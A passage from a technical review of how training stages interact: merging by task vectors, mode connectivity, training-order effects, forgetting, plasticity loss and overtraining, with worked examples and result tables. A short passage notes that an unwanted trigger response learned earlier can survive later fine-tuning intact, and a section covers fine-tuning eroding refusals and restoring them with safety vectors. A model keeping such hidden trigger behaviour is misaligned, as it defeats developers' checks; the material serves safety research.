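In the second term, mix is a random mixture of the current network's weights and the original network's, usually near the midpoint, and L(mix) is the mixed network's loss on images with the cue. Minimizing this term pushes that loss toward 1, which creates a barrier between the current and original networks. Without the target of 1, the loss could grow without limit. In the third term, r(cue) and r(clean) are the current network's average internal representations of a class, just before the output layer, for images with and without the cue. The sum runs over all K classes.

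The barrier term drives the network away from its old mechanism but does not determine which mechanism replaces it. Without the third term, the network sometimes learned to treat the cue as evidence against the class it had previously indicated. The third term favors a mechanism that ignores the cue.

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. In the first stage, 80% of the images had a box, and each method then used the same 2,500 clean images. The last row is a new network with no first stage. The last column shows how often the network's answers follow the box when the photograph no longer matches it, so a network that ignores boxes should score about 10%.

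| Method | No box | Box in usual place | Box in random place | Photograph replaced, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, small rate (0.001) | 69.9% | 98.4% | 15.7% | 90.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium rate (0.01) | 71.3% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| CBFT | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.5% | 9.7% |
| CBFT without the barrier term | 71.6% | 89.9% | 66.3% | 23.5% |
| Training from scratch | 47.5% | 47.4% | 47.5% | 9.7% |

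The first four networks all score about 70% on clean images, so a test on those images would not distinguish them. Yet after ordinary fine-tuning at the small rate, the network's prediction matches the box on 91% of the images with a replaced photograph. CBFT reduces this figure to chance without the drop in accuracy that training from scratch causes.

The method is less successful on CIFAR-100. After a first stage with the same share of boxes, the CBFT network still classified 27.9% of images with a replaced photograph according to the box, compared with about 1% by chance. Without the barrier term, the figure was 95.1%. CBFT also requires the developer to know the cue and have examples with and without it, so it does not directly help against an unwanted rule that nobody has identified.

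### What a later stage inherits

These results suggest that a model will usually keep its earlier mechanism through a later training stage unless something forces a change, such as new data that penalize that mechanism. Photographs with boxes in the wrong places would have raised the loss of any network that followed the boxes, but the clean photographs had no boxes at all. In the ship experiment, a few conflicting examples were enough to change the mechanism.

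Large steps can also force a change, so the low learning rates of late language-model stages favor inheritance. But the learning-rate thresholds from the image experiments do not apply to language models, because Lubana and colleagues used gradient descent with momentum. The optimizers typically used for language models can produce steps of a very different size at the same learning rate.

A model can carry both good and bad mechanisms from one fine-tuning stage into the next. If it learned an unwanted response to a trigger that never appears in later training data, a later stage that changes the model only slightly could leave that response intact while every score on the new data improves.

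### Extending the BERT result to large language models

One argument is that fine-tuned copies of today's large language models will diverge as BERT's did. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, and its fine-tuned copies do not form clear groups. The T5 copies that Qin and colleagues fine-tuned were linearly connected. Perhaps thorough pretraining makes one set of features stand out as the most useful, so every fine-tuned copy ends up using it. Large language models see most of their text only once, and their pretraining stops while the loss is still falling. On this argument, they resemble BERT more than RoBERTa, so different seeds should give them different mechanisms.

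The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. Juneja and colleagues found that RoBERTa copies scored better on HANS and did not form clear groups, but the barriers between them were about as large as those between BERT copies, so the RoBERTa copies may not all have shared one basin.

The argument also treats a single pass through the data as a sign of little training. The BERT models that Kwok and colleagues tested had gone through their pretraining data about 100 times, so they are a poor stand-in for a single-pass model. One pass through trillions of tokens can still involve far more text than 100 passes through a small collection.

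In the closest available test, longer pretraining sometimes raised the barriers between the copies that Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned, contrary to the predicted trend. On one of the BERT tasks where this happened, accuracy after fine-tuning was 84% from the earliest checkpoint and 91% from the last, so the larger barriers did not come from learning the task less well. However, these copies differed by a deliberate perturbation rather than by seed.

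Fine-tuned copies of a large model may also diverge less. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) argues that they are more likely to be linearly connected, because they share a long training history and have so many parameters, but it does not test this. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model also normally keeps the pretrained output layer, which avoids the randomly initialized head that seems to have contributed to BERT's divergence. Single-pass training is therefore weak evidence about whether a model's fine-tuned copies will diverge.

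### Newer experiments

Random seeds still affect fine-tuned language models. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, found that both overall scores and individual predictions varied significantly with the seed on two standard collections of language tasks. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on an ordinary instruction dataset scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. Every model in that comparison became more harmful after fine-tuning, so the seed affected only the size of the increase. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) repeated instruction tuning with three seeds to find the origin of models' cognitive biases, and concluded that they originate in pretraining and are then modified by fine-tuning.

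These seed comparisons measured behavior but did not test for barriers between the models. Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, examined the link between connectivity and generalization in models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model in English and another in a second language, then mixed the two copies' weights in different proportions and tested the results in the second language. For sentence inference and question answering, performance mostly stayed flat across the mixtures, and the English copy did about as well as the copy trained in the second language. For mathematics, the copies were not connected.

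This is limited support for the BERT result. The mathematics comparison included only 4 of the 27 combinations of model and language, because in the rest, training in the second language did not improve on the original model. The criterion for connectivity required the two copies to perform equally well, so it was bound to correlate with generalization to some extent. The copies also differed in the language of their training data, not just their seeds. The main evidence that barriers separate different mechanisms is still the work on BERT and small image classifiers from 2022 and 2023.

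There is newer evidence that an earlier stage affects generalization, whether or not barriers are the reason. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as code numbers, so each model had to learn a map from the statements. The runs differed only in their starting weights and data order, and their final losses were within 5% of each other.

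All the models then learned the same new task of giving the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In the training questions, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The median model scored 89% on new questions of this kind, but scores on questions that mixed the two regions ranged from 7% to 50%. The fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than the pretraining seed.

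Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' internal maps. They trained two poor models to imitate the internal representations of a good one, and continued this training during fine-tuning, which raised their scores on mixed questions to 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs instead made their outputs more like the good model's but left their scores at about 7%. When a penalty during fine-tuning discouraged changes to the internal map, models with poor maps had trouble learning even the training questions. Without the penalty, they had learned those questions by distorting their maps.

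The timing of the data also mattered. In 25 runs, models saw statements relating the Americas to the rest of the world only after pretraining, and none of them generalized to mixed questions.

The pattern partly carries over to real language models. Yang and Park fine-tuned public Pythia models that differed only in their pretraining seeds and tested them on questions that require combining two learned facts. Scores ranged from 21% to 32% at 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% at 410 million. Training the weakest of the smaller models to imitate a strong model's internal representations raised its score from 22% to 40%, but only when the imitation targeted a deep layer.

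## Task vectors, model merging and whether stages act independently

Two training stages could also act independently, each making its own change to the weights regardless of the other. The main evidence for this comes from model merging, in which researchers combine separately trained models by doing arithmetic on their weights.

### Adding, subtracting and averaging

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector, which is a model's parameters after fine-tuning minus its parameters before:

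τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ₀

Here θ₀ stands for the parameters of the original model. Given vectors for several tasks, a merged model is

θ(merged) = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + ...)

where λ is a number that the researcher chooses by testing candidates on held-out data. With one vector and λ = 1, the formula returns the fine-tuned model. A negative λ should remove an ability.

They tested subtraction on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using eight classification tasks such as recognizing traffic signs and handwritten digits. Subtracting a task's vector from the largest CLIP model lowered accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0% on average. Accuracy on ImageNet, the control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting random vectors of the same size lowered task accuracy only to 60.9%, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on how far the weights move. They also fine-tuned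 a copy of GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and made its predictions of ordinary text only slightly worse.

Addition worked nearly as well. A CLIP model with two task vectors added kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialized models. The best merged model with all eight vectors kept 91.2%, so the vectors interfere somewhat. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, and they suggest that this limits the interference. Higher learning rates during fine-tuning hurt the merged models more than the individual ones.

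Averaging is a special case of the same formula, since the average of k fine-tuned copies is θ₀ + (τ₁ + ... + τₖ)/k. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) averaged CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings, motivated by the finding that fine-tuned copies often share a basin. A plain average of all 72 models scored 80.0%, slightly below the best single model's 80.4%. A greedy method, which ranks the models by held-out accuracy and adds each to the average only if held-out accuracy does not fall, reached 81.0%. On five sets of images that differ from the training photographs, such as sketches, the greedy average scored 50.8% and the best single model 47.8%.

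Gains on recent language models are smaller. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) merged publicly available fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen3 models, using 12 versions per model, whose purposes could overlap or conflict. Across 16 benchmarks, only plain task arithmetic reliably beat the original model, generally by less than 1%, while five more elaborate methods did not. Merging can also severely damage one of the combined abilities. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) merged a small Gemma model trained to refuse harmful prompts with another trained to classify prompts as harmful or not. The merged model still refused harmful prompts but largely lost the ability to classify them.

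In all these experiments, each task vector comes from a separate training run that starts from the same checkpoint, whereas training stages happen one after another. A successful merge shows that two changes can coexist in one model, but it doesn't show whether the second run would have produced the same change if it had started from a model that already had the first.

### Why the order of training can matter

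Suppose that stage A alone would change the starting parameters θ₀ by τ_A, and stage B alone would change them by τ_B. If the updates add, running both stages in either order gives θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B. Stage A may still affect the finished model's behavior, but stage B changes the parameters by the same amount as it would have without stage A.

Additivity can also fail in the model's outputs. Even if stage B adds the same τ_B to the weights whatever came before, τ_B may change the outputs differently when the model already has τ_A, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights.

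One gradient step on each task is enough to show how additivity fails in the weights. Let η be the learning rate, and let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two tasks' losses at θ₀. Let H_A and H_B be the Hessians (matrices of second derivatives) of those losses at θ₀. The entry in row i and column j of H_B is the rate at which component i of B's gradient changes as parameter j increases.

A step on A moves the parameters by −ηg_A. This changes B's gradient from g_B to about g_B − ηH_B g_A. The step on B uses the new gradient, so training on A and then B gives

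θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

Swapping A and B gives the result of the opposite order:

θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B

Subtracting the second result from the first leaves

(A then B) − (B then A) = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

This is exact if both losses are quadratic, and a good approximation for other smooth losses if the steps are small. It assumes plain gradient descent. With other optimizers, the order can matter in further ways.

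The earlier linear model, which predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2, works as an example. Task A has the input (1, 0) with target 1, so its loss is (w1 − 1)². Task B has the input (1, 1) with target 2, so its loss is (w1 + w2 − 2)². Training uses a learning rate of 0.1 and starts from (0, 0), where the gradients are g_A = (−2, 0) and g_B = (−4, −4). H_A has a 2 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and every entry of H_B is 2.

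| Training | Weights after one step | Weights after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | (0.20, 0.00) | (0.56, 0.36) |
| B, then A | (0.40, 0.40) | (0.52, 0.40) |
| Sum of the separate steps | n/a | (0.60, 0.40) |

The two orders differ by (0.04, −0.04). The formula gives the same answer, since H_B g_A = (−4, −4) and H_A g_B = (−8, 0), and 0.1² times their difference is (0.04, −0.04).

Neither order produces the sum of the separate steps. After the step on A, the model predicts 0.2 for B's input instead of 0. This makes its error on B smaller, so the step on B moves each weight by 0.36 instead of 0.40.

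The difference is zero if neither task's update changes the other task's gradient. That would happen here if A's input were (1, −1), because training on it would not change the prediction for (1, 1). Perpendicular updates are enough in this linear model, but not in general. For example, in the model that predicts a·b·x, changing only a usually changes the gradient for b, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

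Small learning rates help less than the η² suggests. Halving the rate cuts the difference to a quarter for one step on each task, but a stage has many steps. If each stage takes n steps and the gradients change slowly, the difference grows roughly as (ηn)², so it depends on how far each stage moves the weights. A late stage with a low learning rate can still interact strongly with an earlier one if it runs long enough.

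Comparing A then B with B then A can also miss a strong effect of the first stage on the second. If A and B are the same task, for example, the two orders are identical, so the difference is exactly zero. The second step is still smaller than the first, because the first has already reduced the error.

### Why separately trained changes often combine

Task arithmetic must rely partly on the network's nonlinear behavior, according to results in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023). The paper tested a simpler explanation, that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network's output is nearly linear in them, which would make the effects of two vectors add automatically. It compared CLIP with its linear approximation around the pretrained weights. With the vectors of eight tasks added to both versions of the smallest model, the real network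 averaged 71.4% accuracy on the tasks and the linear approximation 57.1%. Training the linear approximation itself on each task produced vectors that combined better, and the merged model reached 76.5%.

The explanation they propose is weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs. For an input x from task A, this requires

f(x; θ₀ + aτ_A + bτ_B) = f(x; θ₀ + aτ_A)

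where f is the network's output and a and b are the multiples of each vector. To measure how far a model departs from this, the researchers take inputs from each task and find how often adding the other task's vector changes the prediction. In CLIP, such changes were rare near the pretrained weights but became more common when both multiples exceeded 1.

Pretraining seems to produce this property. When the team fine-tuned the smallest model's architecture from random weights, the separate models averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but the merged model scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, a 2026 analysis, argues that linearized training helps because it makes task vectors closer to perpendicular, and proposes a training penalty that does this directly.

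The definition of weight disentanglement assumes that the tasks share no inputs. This is reasonable for traffic signs and satellite images, but less so for safety training and later assistant training, which both affect how a model answers requests. A medical assistant, for example, should answer most questions about drug doses and refuse a few.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found a related pattern inside networks. They took two models, θ₁ and θ₂, fine-tuned from one checkpoint on different tasks, and mixed their weights. At each layer, the activity of the mixture was close to the same mixture of the two models' activities:

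f_ℓ(aθ₁ + (1−a)θ₂) ≈ a·f_ℓ(θ₁) + (1−a)·f_ℓ(θ₂)

Here f_ℓ is the activity at layer ℓ and a is now the first model's share, between 0 and 1. They call this cross-task linearity. It would explain averaging, because the averaged model's activity is close to the average of the copies' activities. It would also explain addition. The merged model θ₀ + λ(τ_A + τ_B) is halfway between θ₀ + 2λτ_A and θ₀ + 2λτ_B, which each add one task vector at twice the scale, so its activity should be close to the average of theirs.

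They also bounded the error in this approximation for the network's output. Apart from higher-order terms, it is at most

½·a(1−a)·C·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where C measures how sharply the output curves as the weights change, and the last factor is the squared distance between the models. The approximation is therefore good if the models are close together and the network is nearly linear in that region. In their experiments, longer pretraining improved it. Zhou and colleagues tested image networks and T5, and left a thorough study of large language models to later work.

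Cross-task linearity does not make training stages independent. It holds exactly in the two-weight example, which is a linear model, but the order of training still matters there because the first step changes the error that the second step corrects. Weight disentanglement comes closer to independence, since a stage that doesn't change the outputs on another task's inputs doesn't change the errors there either. But that stage can still change how the model learns from those errors, as in the a·b·x model, where the settings (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) give the same outputs but lead to different updates.

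### Old fine-tuning on an updated model

A more direct test of additivity is to apply the changes learned in fine-tuning to a model that has since had other training. Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023) did this with RoBERTa-base in *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*. They fine-tuned the original model on two tasks, MNLI and classifying relations between chemicals and proteins, and separately continued its pretraining on biomedical papers. At intervals during this pretraining, they applied the old fine-tuning changes to the updated model without any more task training.

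Continued pretraining made the old changes less effective, but they still helped. Performance with them dropped quickly at first, then leveled off well above that of the updated model without them. With full additivity, the old changes would have kept working as well as before.

The team then pretrained the model on product reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order. The old changes still helped after every round, and they worked best after the last one, even though the model had received the most additional training by then. Qin and colleagues suggest that news is the closest of the four sources to RoBERTa's original data. If so, the kind of intervening training can matter more than the amount.

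They also fine-tuned the model updated with biomedical papers using the old changes as a starting point, training only adapters. Across six tasks, adapters averaged 77.7% when they started from random weights, 79.6% when they started from an old adapter for the same task, and 78.5% when they started from one for a different kind of task. Here an earlier fine-tuning stage did affect the result of a later one, but random adapters are a weak baseline because they have had no training.

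### Early and late layers that depend on each other

Most of the merging experiments move whole task vectors. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, instead split the changes from fine-tuning by depth and tested whether the late-layer changes work without the early-layer ones. A model and its fine-tuned descendant have the same architecture, so the early layers of either can feed into the late layers of either, which gives four combinations.

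For each combination, Zhou measured a margin, the logit of the fine-tuned model's preferred next token minus the logit of the base model's preferred next token. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Replacing the base model's late layers with the fine-tuned ones should raise this margin. If the effects of early and late changes add, the increase should be the same whichever model supplies the early layers.

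In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the fine-tuned model's late layers raised the log-odds of its token over the base model's by an average of 0.76 on top of the base model's early layers and 2.44 on top of its own. The first increase roughly doubles the odds and the second multiplies them by about 11, so the effect of the late changes depended heavily on the early ones. These figures are for the first token on which the two models disagree. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the dependence was 56% as large.

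Not all fine-tuning has this effect. In OpenMath2, a Llama model fine-tuned on mathematics, the late layers raised the margin on mathematics prompts by 3.43 when combined with the base model's early layers and by 3.28 with OpenMath2's own. In two other models, one trained on code and one on biomedical text, the late layers' effect on a general set of prompts also had almost no dependence on which early layers were used.

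To find out what creates the dependence, Zhou fine-tuned pairs of models on identical answers in four formats. One model in each pair saw an ordinary instruction for the format, such as a request for JSON, and the other saw a made-up code word. Both learned to produce the right format almost every time. The dependence was larger with the code words in all six pairs of runs. The difference was 5.56 in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B. A plausible reason is that the base model's early layers already recognize ordinary instructions, while the code words require new early processing.

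This is good evidence against additivity within a single fine-tuning run, but weaker evidence about separate stages. A task vector normally includes the changes to both early and late layers, so adding whole vectors can work even if those changes depend on each other. The result does suggest one way stages could interact, which is that a later stage that alters only the early layers could disable the changes an earlier stage made to the late layers.

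### Restoring safety by adding a vector

Whether task vectors add has a practical use in safety. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and a developer may want to restore them without repeating safety training. The usual approach is to fine-tune a copy of the safe model on harmful responses and subtract the result from the safe model. This gives a safety vector, τ_safe, which the developer adds to the weakened model:

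θ(repaired) = θ₀ + τ_user + λτ_safe

Here θ₀ is the original safe model and τ_user is the change from the later fine-tuning. *The Forgotten Shield* (2026) applies a version of this to medical models that lost safety in fine-tuning. It makes the safety vector perpendicular to the vector for medical skill, so that restoring safety interferes less with what the model learned about medicine.

In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured how well such repairs work and what downsides they have. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on ordinary tasks with some harmful examples mixed in, which is a harsher test than purely benign fine-tuning. RESTA, an existing method, adds a fixed safety vector like the one above, while TRACE adds a specially trained vector. The first three columns of figures give the share of responses to harmful requests that a safety classifier judged safe.

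| Model and ordinary task | No repair | RESTA | TRACE | Change in task accuracy with TRACE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, summarizing dialogue | 11% | 13% | 100% | −0.6 |
| Llama, database queries | 20% | 21% | 98% | +1.0 |
| Llama, school mathematics | 12% | 21% | 100% | −0.1 |
| Qwen, summarizing dialogue | 2% | 30% | 98% | −0.1 |
| Qwen, database queries | 4% | 4% | 94% | +0.8 |
| Qwen, school mathematics | 1% | 50% | 100% | −1.7 |

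Adding the TRACE vector after purely benign fine-tuning on the same tasks changed task accuracy by at most half a point. But the safety figures come only from models trained on data that included harmful examples.

The fixed vector is the better test of whether safety adds by itself, and it mostly failed. It raised Llama's safety rate from 18% to 99% when the model had been fine-tuned on just 100 harmful examples, which fits the idea that vectors add best when the weights have moved only a little. But the same repair raised Qwen's rate only from 3% to 10%. *EnchTable* (2025) extracts its safety vector with a form of the linearized training that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found helpful, yet in tests by Li and colleagues it did only about as well as RESTA on the mixed data.

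TRACE succeeds because it trains the vector on a model that keeps changing. It repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model a little further on harmful and harmless data. After each step, it freezes the copy and adjusts the vector so that the two together refuse harmful requests but still do ordinary tasks. The finished vector therefore works on many altered versions of the same model, including ones whose training data the developer never saw.

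A little retraining can work just as well when benign data caused the damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), ten safety examples were enough to reduce the success rate of harmful requests to zero after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. The main advantage of a reusable vector is that a company fine-tuning models for many customers can add it to each model without retraining.

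Merging for other purposes can weaken safety. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models with their base models. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic output fell to about the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed.

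## What continual learning shows about forgetting and the ability to keep learning

A later training stage can unintentionally damage what a model learned in an earlier one. Researchers in continual learning study this by training one network on a sequence of tasks and testing it on the earlier ones. The network often loses much of an earlier skill, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

An early fine-tuning stage can make a model more or less resistant to forgetting, reduce its ability to learn new tasks, or change how it generalizes from data it has learned. A single score after later fine-tuning can combine these effects. For example, a model may do badly on a new task because it couldn't fit the training examples, or because it fit them in a way that doesn't work on new ones.

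### Flat and steep directions

Suppose training on task A ends at the parameters θ_A, and later training moves them by Δ. If the move is small, the new loss on A is approximately

L_A(θ_A + Δ) ≈ L_A(θ_A) + g_A·Δ + ½ ΔᵀH_AΔ

where g_A and H_A are the gradient and Hessian of A's loss at θ_A. Near a minimum the gradient is close to zero, which leaves the last term. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write it as

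forgetting ≈ ½ ‖Δ‖² κ

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance moved and κ is the curvature of A's loss in the direction of the move. Damage therefore depends on direction as well as distance.

A hypothetical model has two weights, w1 and w2, measured from their values at the end of task A, and A's loss is 50w1² + 0.5w2². The curvature is 100 along w1 and 1 along w2, so moving w1 by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while moving w2 by the same amount raises it by only 0.005. Task B's loss is (w1 + w2 − 1)², which is zero whenever the weights sum to 1. Plain gradient descent on B changes both weights equally and ends at (0.5, 0.5), where A's loss is much higher than at some other solutions to B.

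Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a penalty for moving important weights. Training on B then minimizes

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

The sum runs over all parameters, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i is the Fisher information of parameter i, an average squared gradient on task A that estimates the curvature. In the example, F is 100 for w1 and 1 for w2.

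| Training on B | Final weights | Distance moved | Rise in A's loss | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.71 | 12.6 | 0 |
| With the penalty, λ = 0.1 | (0.01, 0.94) | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.002 |

The penalized model moves farther but forgets about 28 times less, because nearly all of its movement is in the flat direction. It fits B slightly worse, and a larger λ would worsen that fit further.

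This local account is limited because the penalty considers each parameter separately and relies on importance values measured before the new training. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026) finds that which parameters are important changes considerably during SFT. For safety training, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) similarly argues that a direction that is harmless at the start of fine-tuning can become harmful later, so a fixed map of sensitive directions is reliable only very close to the starting point.

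The gradient term also matters if the first task was only partly learned. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) reports on one small image network in which this term accounted for 57% of the damage when forgetting was slow. When the network used frozen pretrained features, it learned the first task well, and curvature again caused most of the damage.

Watts and colleagues tested the approximation on 60-million-parameter language models fine-tuned on code. It usually overestimated forgetting. It was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates but less so at high ones, so it is more useful as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

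*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* reports that loss curvature could also erase fine-tuned behavior when a 70-million-parameter Pythia model was trained on pretraining data again, even though the fine-tuning and pretraining data did not pull the weights in opposite directions. A developer therefore can't assume that a safety behavior will last just because later data never contradict it.

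### Whether later training has to leave the first basin

In the example, A's loss stays below 0.5 on the whole straight line from the first solution to the penalized one. In *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020), Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues found something similar in small image classifiers. They trained a network on one task, then trained one copy of it on a second task alone and another on both tasks together. The loss on the first task stayed low on the straight line from the original network to the copy trained on both tasks, but rose on the line to the other copy. The loss on the second task also stayed low on the line between the two copies. These low-loss paths depended on a shared starting point.

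So in these networks, the first task's basin already contained a good solution to both tasks. Ordinary sequential training still left the basin because nothing in the second task's data kept it there. This is further evidence that a basin does not confine later updates.

Replay supplies the missing gradient by mixing some old data into the new. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model on up to 50 billion more tokens of mostly mathematical text after general pretraining. Without replay, the model's general language scores fell as this stage grew longer. Adding 8 billion tokens of the original kind of text kept those scores higher at every length. After SFT, the model with replay also solved 21.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 19.3% without it. This benefit is less certain, because both smaller and larger amounts of replay gave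 worse results than none.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained a network on a long sequence of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two new categories of ImageNet photographs. They reset the output layer for each task and kept the other weights. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a linear model achieves. Forgetting cannot explain the fall, because each score covers only the task the network had just learned. Regularly resetting a few little-used units prevented most of the decline.

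The image result shows that training history can reduce a model's ability to learn. Proposed causes include units that stop responding to any input, growing weights and a more sharply curved loss surface. But the result is weak evidence that one round of fine-tuning has this effect, because a language model goes through a handful of stages rather than thousands of unrelated ones, and it starts with features that help with most later tasks.

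Qi and colleagues ran a closer test by varying a fine-tuning stage. They trained copies of a one-billion-parameter model for between 1 and 32 passes through 100,000 worked mathematics problems, then put every copy through the same reinforcement learning. Copies that had made more passes gained less from reinforcement learning. This could be a loss of plasticity, but both stages drew problems from the same sources, so the extra passes may have already taught most of what reinforcement learning would have added.

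### When longer pretraining makes a model more fragile

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, that had been pretrained on different numbers of tokens. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same instruction data. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Afterward, it scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following and about 2% lower on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. That put it roughly level with a checkpoint pretrained on half as many tokens. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens.

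To find the cause, they pretrained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, as did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. With enough pretraining, a model's fragility can therefore eventually grow faster than its quality.

Their theoretical model shows how this could happen. It is a network of two linear layers that learns the features of its task one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. Let σ be the size of the next feature, d the width of the network and γ² the variance of the noise that later hits every weight. Learning the feature changes the expected loss after noise by about

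2dγ²σ − σ²

The first term is the extra damage from noise, because each new feature needs weights that noise can disturb. The second is the improvement in the original model. Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of size 2 then lowers the noisy loss by 3, while learning one of size 0.1 raises it by 0.04. Late in pretraining, only small features remain to be learned, and learning each one makes the original model slightly better and the disturbed model slightly worse.

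"Harder to fine-tune" can mean here that a model forgets more of what it learned before or that it learns the new task less well. Forgetting is the main finding, and the reduced ability to learn is less common. When Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each small model, longer pretraining eventually raised the loss on the original web text in four of six fine-tuning tasks, but it raised the loss on the new task in only two. When they trained OLMo-1B to handle images, longer pretraining kept improving its scores on the image tasks even as its losses elsewhere grew.

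Springer and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison of public checkpoints. The learning rate falls during pretraining, so later checkpoints have a lower learning rate as well as more training data. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling rate is the real cause. Small steps can settle in sharply curved regions that large steps would bounce out of. SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, had a constant learning rate for most of its pretraining. Its sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. The amount it forgot in later fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

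The timing is suggestive, but Rofin and colleagues say it doesn't establish causation. Springer and colleagues trained small models that all finished at a learning rate of zero, and longer training still made them more fragile, which is evidence that the final learning rate isn't the whole explanation. But a longer run on the same schedule also includes more steps at low rates, so these experiments don't fully separate the effect of longer training from that of low learning rates.

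Qi and colleagues also let the learning rate decay fully in every run, and they found less harm. They pretrained one-billion-parameter models on up to 320 billion tokens, then gave them all the same mathematical training, SFT and reinforcement learning. On reasoning tasks outside mathematics, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 65.3% with 80 billion tokens of pretraining to 62.6% with 320 billion. The accuracy of the model's single best guess rose slightly, from 27.5% to 28.3%. This is better evidence that the benefits of pretraining level off than that long pretraining does serious damage. Their longest run used about a tenth as many tokens as the OLMo-1B checkpoints, so it may have been too short to show the larger effect.

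Watts and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the overtraining result, tested whether a developer can reduce the fragility by pretraining with sharpness-aware minimization. At each step, this optimizer moves the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This favors weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. The researchers pretrained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on code. At the same loss on code, loss on web text had risen by about 0.5 for the model pretrained with the usual optimizer and 0.1 for the one pretrained with the sharpness-aware optimizer. The advantage remained when the two models had equal pretraining loss, so weaker pretraining doesn't explain it.

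Watts and colleagues then varied only midtraining. They trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the same 50 billion tokens, one of them with a sharpness-aware optimizer. The copies' average benchmark scores were then 43.2 and 42.9. After both were fine-tuned to fit the new data equally well, the sharpness-aware copy had forgotten 31% less with one mathematics dataset, 22% less with another and 35% less with general instruction data, but it did not forget less with music data. So the optimizer used in an early stage can change how much a model later forgets, even when the training data is the same and benchmark scores before fine-tuning are nearly equal. The researchers tested only SFT and compression, so it's unknown whether the benefit extends to preference training or reinforcement learning.

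### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

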